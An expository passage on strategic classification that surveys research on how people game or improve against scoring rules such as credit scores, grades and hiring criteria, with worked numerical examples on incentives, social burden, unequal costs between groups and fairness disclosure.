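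If cheating and copying each added 5 an hour, she could match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and have 12 minutes left over. No weights would then get her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a deployer can get subjects to put all their effort into one action only if no mix of other actions produces inputs at least as high with less effort. When this condition holds, a linear rule is enough, and an efficient algorithm can find the weights.

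The strategy-robust rule moves weight towards inputs that are hard to change, whereas the teacher's rule uses two marks that are both easy for the student to fake, and works because studying raises them together. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that a rule nobody can influence also gives nobody a reason to improve. For example, the 94 points that SCHUFA gives for a long-held address are hard to game, but they only encourage people not to move.

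People sometimes respond to a model in ways that aren't gaming but leave them worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child-welfare risk tool that counts a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps. Families may avoid help they need because they fear a high score.

The student in this model always wants a higher grade and knows how each hour she spends will affect it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to pass-or-fail rules, where people work just hard enough to be fairly sure of passing, and to people who do not fully understand the rule or what their efforts affect. Such ignorance can make a well-designed rule fail. If both marks count equally, a student who does not realise that studying also helps with her homework will expect 1 point from an hour of study and 1.5 from an hour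 of cheating.

### Which inputs change the outcome

A teacher knows that students learn the material by studying and not by copying, but a lender may not know what makes people repay. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that hires partly based on applicants' contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers simply contribute more, the rule encourages contributions that don't improve anyone's programming.

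Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule $f$ causes by the average change in the label,

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X:=\Delta(x,f)}\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where the first term is the average label people would have with the inputs they choose in response to $f$. To prove that designing such rules requires causal knowledge, they imagine a procedure that takes any set of data and costs and either finds a rule with $I(f) > 0$ or reports that none exists. The company could use it to learn whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions. It would make skill the label and set the costs so that people could change only their contributions. If the procedure found a rule, contributions must cause skill, and if it found none, the cause must run the other way. (The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes.) Past records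 generally cannot settle such questions, so the procedure would need another source of knowledge, such as an experiment.

In an invented example, 90% of loan applicants with low recorded debts repay their loans, and 70% of those with high ones do. An applicant can lower her recorded debt by paying it off, or she can hide it by borrowing from a relative who does not report to the credit bureau. Hiding the debt does not help her repay the new loan, but paying it off may, unless applicants with high debts repay less often only because more of them are careless with money.

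To find out, the lender makes loans to 1,000 applicants with high recorded debts and offers a random 500 of them a small reward for reducing those debts first. The reward leads 200 people, who are typical of the group, to do so. If they all pay off their debts, and debt fully explains the difference in repayment, 390 of the 500 will repay their loans instead of 350. If they all hide their debts, the number stays at 350. A result of 370 could mean that half of them hid their debts, or that debt explains only half of the difference. Either way, the reward increases repayment, but the lender's model now overestimates how many of these 200 people will repay, predicting 90% when only 80% do. People's responses can therefore improve outcomes and still make a model less accurate.

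Recorded debt does not itself affect repayment, but a rule that uses it can still encourage improvement. If hiding a debt costs an applicant 0.1 and paying it off costs 0.3, she hides it. If the bureau raised the cost of hiding to 0.5, she would pay the debt off under the same lending formula. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the deployer uses only an input that is an effect of the label. People still improve if working on a real cause makes that input easier to raise.

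### People who can fake or improve

Neither faking nor honest effort is certain to work. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, faking costs her 0.1 and paying down her debts costs 0.4. Her best choice depends on how likely each is to get her the loan:

| Chance that faking works | Chance that paying down works | Net gain from faking | Net gain from paying down | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
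| 80% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.5 | Fake |
| 50% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.5 | Pay down |
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | Fake |
| 5% | 60% | −0.05 | 0.2 | Pay down |
| 5% | 30% | −0.05 | −0.1 | Neither |

If the lender's checks reduce the chance that faking works from 80% to 50%, an applicant with a steady income starts paying down her debts. Someone with an irregular income, whose attempts to pay down debt fail 40% of the time, keeps faking. Much stricter checks would get him to pay down his debts too, but people with even worse prospects would give up.

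### What accuracy costs good borrowers

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proposed a measure of what a rule costs the people it ought to accept. The *social burden* of a classifier $f$ is the average cost, among people with a favourable label, of the cheapest change that would get them accepted:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big].$$

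When the lender raises its cut-off from 600 to 650, 50 of the 100 good borrowers have to fake their scores to qualify. Faking costs 1 for a borrower with a true score of 600 and 0.02 for one with 649, and the average for the 50 is 0.51. The other 50 bear no cost, so the social burden, which is the average cost across all 100 good borrowers, is 0.255.

| Cut-off | Mistakes | Social burden | Total cost to good borrowers |
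|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 610 | 40 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 625 | 25 | 0.065 | 6.5 |
| 640 | 10 | 0.164 | 16.4 |
| 650 | 0 | 0.255 | 25.5 |

Raising the cut-off from 600 to 601 prevents one bad loan and leaves good borrowers worse off by a total of 0.02, where 1 is the value of a loan to an applicant. The last one-point increase, from 649 to 650, also prevents one bad loan but leaves good borrowers worse off by a total of 1.

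Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds whenever people need more effort or money to look more likely to repay and none to look less likely. Any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary one after people respond also imposes a higher social burden, and the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden that a deployer could justify by accuracy. They argue that deployers should often choose a rule between these two. After a disaster, for example, an aid agency that ignores gaming wastes scarce supplies, but the people who most need help may be the least able to meet a stricter test.

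The trade-off also makes the lender's retraining look better. At 625, where retraining stopped, good borrowers pay only about a quarter of what they would pay at 650. Milli and colleagues make a similar argument for such equilibria.

Social burden can understate the harm to honest people, because it counts only the cost of faking, even for those who refuse to fake and lose the loan instead. If half of the good borrowers below 650 refuse, those 25 each lose a loan worth 1, while the other 25 still pay about 0.51 each. The total loss rises from 25.5 to about 38, but the social burden stays the same. Manual checks avoid both losses, if the lender can afford them.

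### Unequal burdens

Milli and colleagues examined how the burden differs between groups, using 301,536 US credit scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If each extra point costs everyone the same, a higher cut-off therefore widens the gap between the burdens on Black and white borrowers who repay. The gap is larger still if Black borrowers find it harder to raise their scores, for instance because lower wages make it harder to pay off debts. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed the costs of raising them, and the data do not show whether anyone changed a score to get a loan.

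Equal approval rates do not solve this problem. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) tested every pair of whole-number cut-offs, one for each group, on similar credit data. Classifiers that met standard fairness measures still left Black applicants with higher manipulation costs. The paper looks for cut-offs that remove this difference, but lenders are rarely free to set separate cut-offs by race.

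Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied a deployer that must use one rule for two groups, one of which can manipulate at a lower cost. They mention that richer families can more easily afford courses that teach tricks for the SAT, a US college admissions test. They proved that any sensible rule errs by accepting unqualified people from the low-cost group and rejecting qualified people from the high-cost group. The lender whose applicants faked points at a cost of either 0.01 or 0.02 each made both mistakes. At a cut-off of 675, all 25 of its bad loans went to applicants with the lower cost, and all 25 of the good borrowers it refused had the higher cost.

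Hu and colleagues found cases in which paying part of the disadvantaged group's manipulation costs makes both groups worse off. In one, inputs run from 0 to 1, and members of the disadvantaged group are qualified from 0.3 upwards. Without a subsidy, the deployer does best with a cut-off of about 0.398, which classifies that group perfectly but lets in some unqualified members of the other group. If the deployer can subsidise manipulation, it pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546.

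Even with the subsidy, a disadvantaged applicant at 0.35 must now pay about 0.99 instead of 0.47, and those between 0.3 and 0.348 are qualified but no longer accepted. In the other group, the unqualified lose their places and many of the qualified pay more. Only the deployer gains, because the subsidy lets it set a stricter standard without losing as many qualified applicants. Hu and colleagues say that a deployer can avoid this by keeping its standard unchanged when it introduces the subsidy.

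*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers a subsidy that lowers the cost of real improvement but not the cost of faking. Once the subsidy is large enough, increasing it further narrows the difference between groups in how many people improve. Under some assumptions about costs, the deployer also gains. The result is theoretical, and a real programme would have to tell improvement from faking before paying anyone.

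### Publishing a fairness rule

People can also respond strategically to a model designed to treat groups more equally. For example, 50% of advantaged applicants and 40% of disadvantaged applicants might pass a university's test. The university then replaces the test with a volunteer work requirement, which 40% of each group meet at first. If half of the remaining advantaged applicants have the means to arrange some volunteer work, 70% of that group will qualify. If the disadvantaged group stays at 40%, the gap will have grown from 10 percentage points to 30. Researchers call this *fairness reversal*.

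Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partial Fairness Awareness* that secrecy is not a good solution, because qualified people are rejected more often when they have to guess the rule. They present this as a general theorem, but there is a loss only if somebody guesses wrong in a way that affects the decision. The lender with a secret cut-off of 600, for example, would not have refused any good borrower.

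They propose publishing a list of possible fairness requirements without revealing which one the deployer uses. In experiments on real and synthetic data, this reduced differences between groups and let in more qualified people than full disclosure or full secrecy did. But they also proved that people who deal with the system repeatedly will learn the real requirement. The effect should then be much the same as publishing it, so it is not obvious why the advantage would last.

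### Whether gaming is always an error

Hardt and colleagues treat every change of inputs as gaming for the deployer to undo. Podimata points out that qualified people also have a reason to change their inputs if they know they would otherwise be rejected. Miller and colleagues note that calling a response "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement from the deployer's point of view. They cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a rule used to judge them.

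The man with more than €300,000 and no debts had a SCHUFA score of 695, 14 points short of "good". If he gained those points by timing his applications to suit the formula, he would be gaming the score, but the new score would measure his creditworthiness more accurately.

Whether gaming corrects more mistakes than it causes depends on who does it. A lender that wants to minimize mistakes sets its cut-off where fewer than half of the people just below it would repay. Suppose 40 out of 100 such people would. If all 100 fake their way past the cut-off, they correct 40 mistakes and cause 60. If 30 of the 40 who would repay fake but only 10 of the other 60 do, they correct 30 mistakes and cause 10. Gaming therefore improves accuracy here only if it is more common among people who would repay than among others with the same score. Hu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would be, since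 the ability to manipulate often depends on money and social advantage.

Whether gaming is harmful also depends on whose losses count. A lender that earns 15 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one will refuse a group of 100 people if only 70 of them would repay. If all 100 get loans by faking their inputs, the lender wrongly accepts 30 people instead of wrongly refusing 70, but it loses 450 overall. The lender can reasonably call this harmful, and the 70 good borrowers have an equally reasonable claim that it corrected an injustice.

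The case against treating all gaming as error is strongest when the deployer has already allowed for it. With a cut-off of 650, the lender relies on some good borrowers to game their scores, even though it is trying to defeat gaming. If a good borrower with a score of 620 is honest, she loses the loan and the lender loses a good customer. Hu and colleagues proved that in some cases the deployer and both groups would prefer a world in which nobody could manipulate. The lender and its good borrowers would prefer that too, but one borrower cannot create it by being honest.
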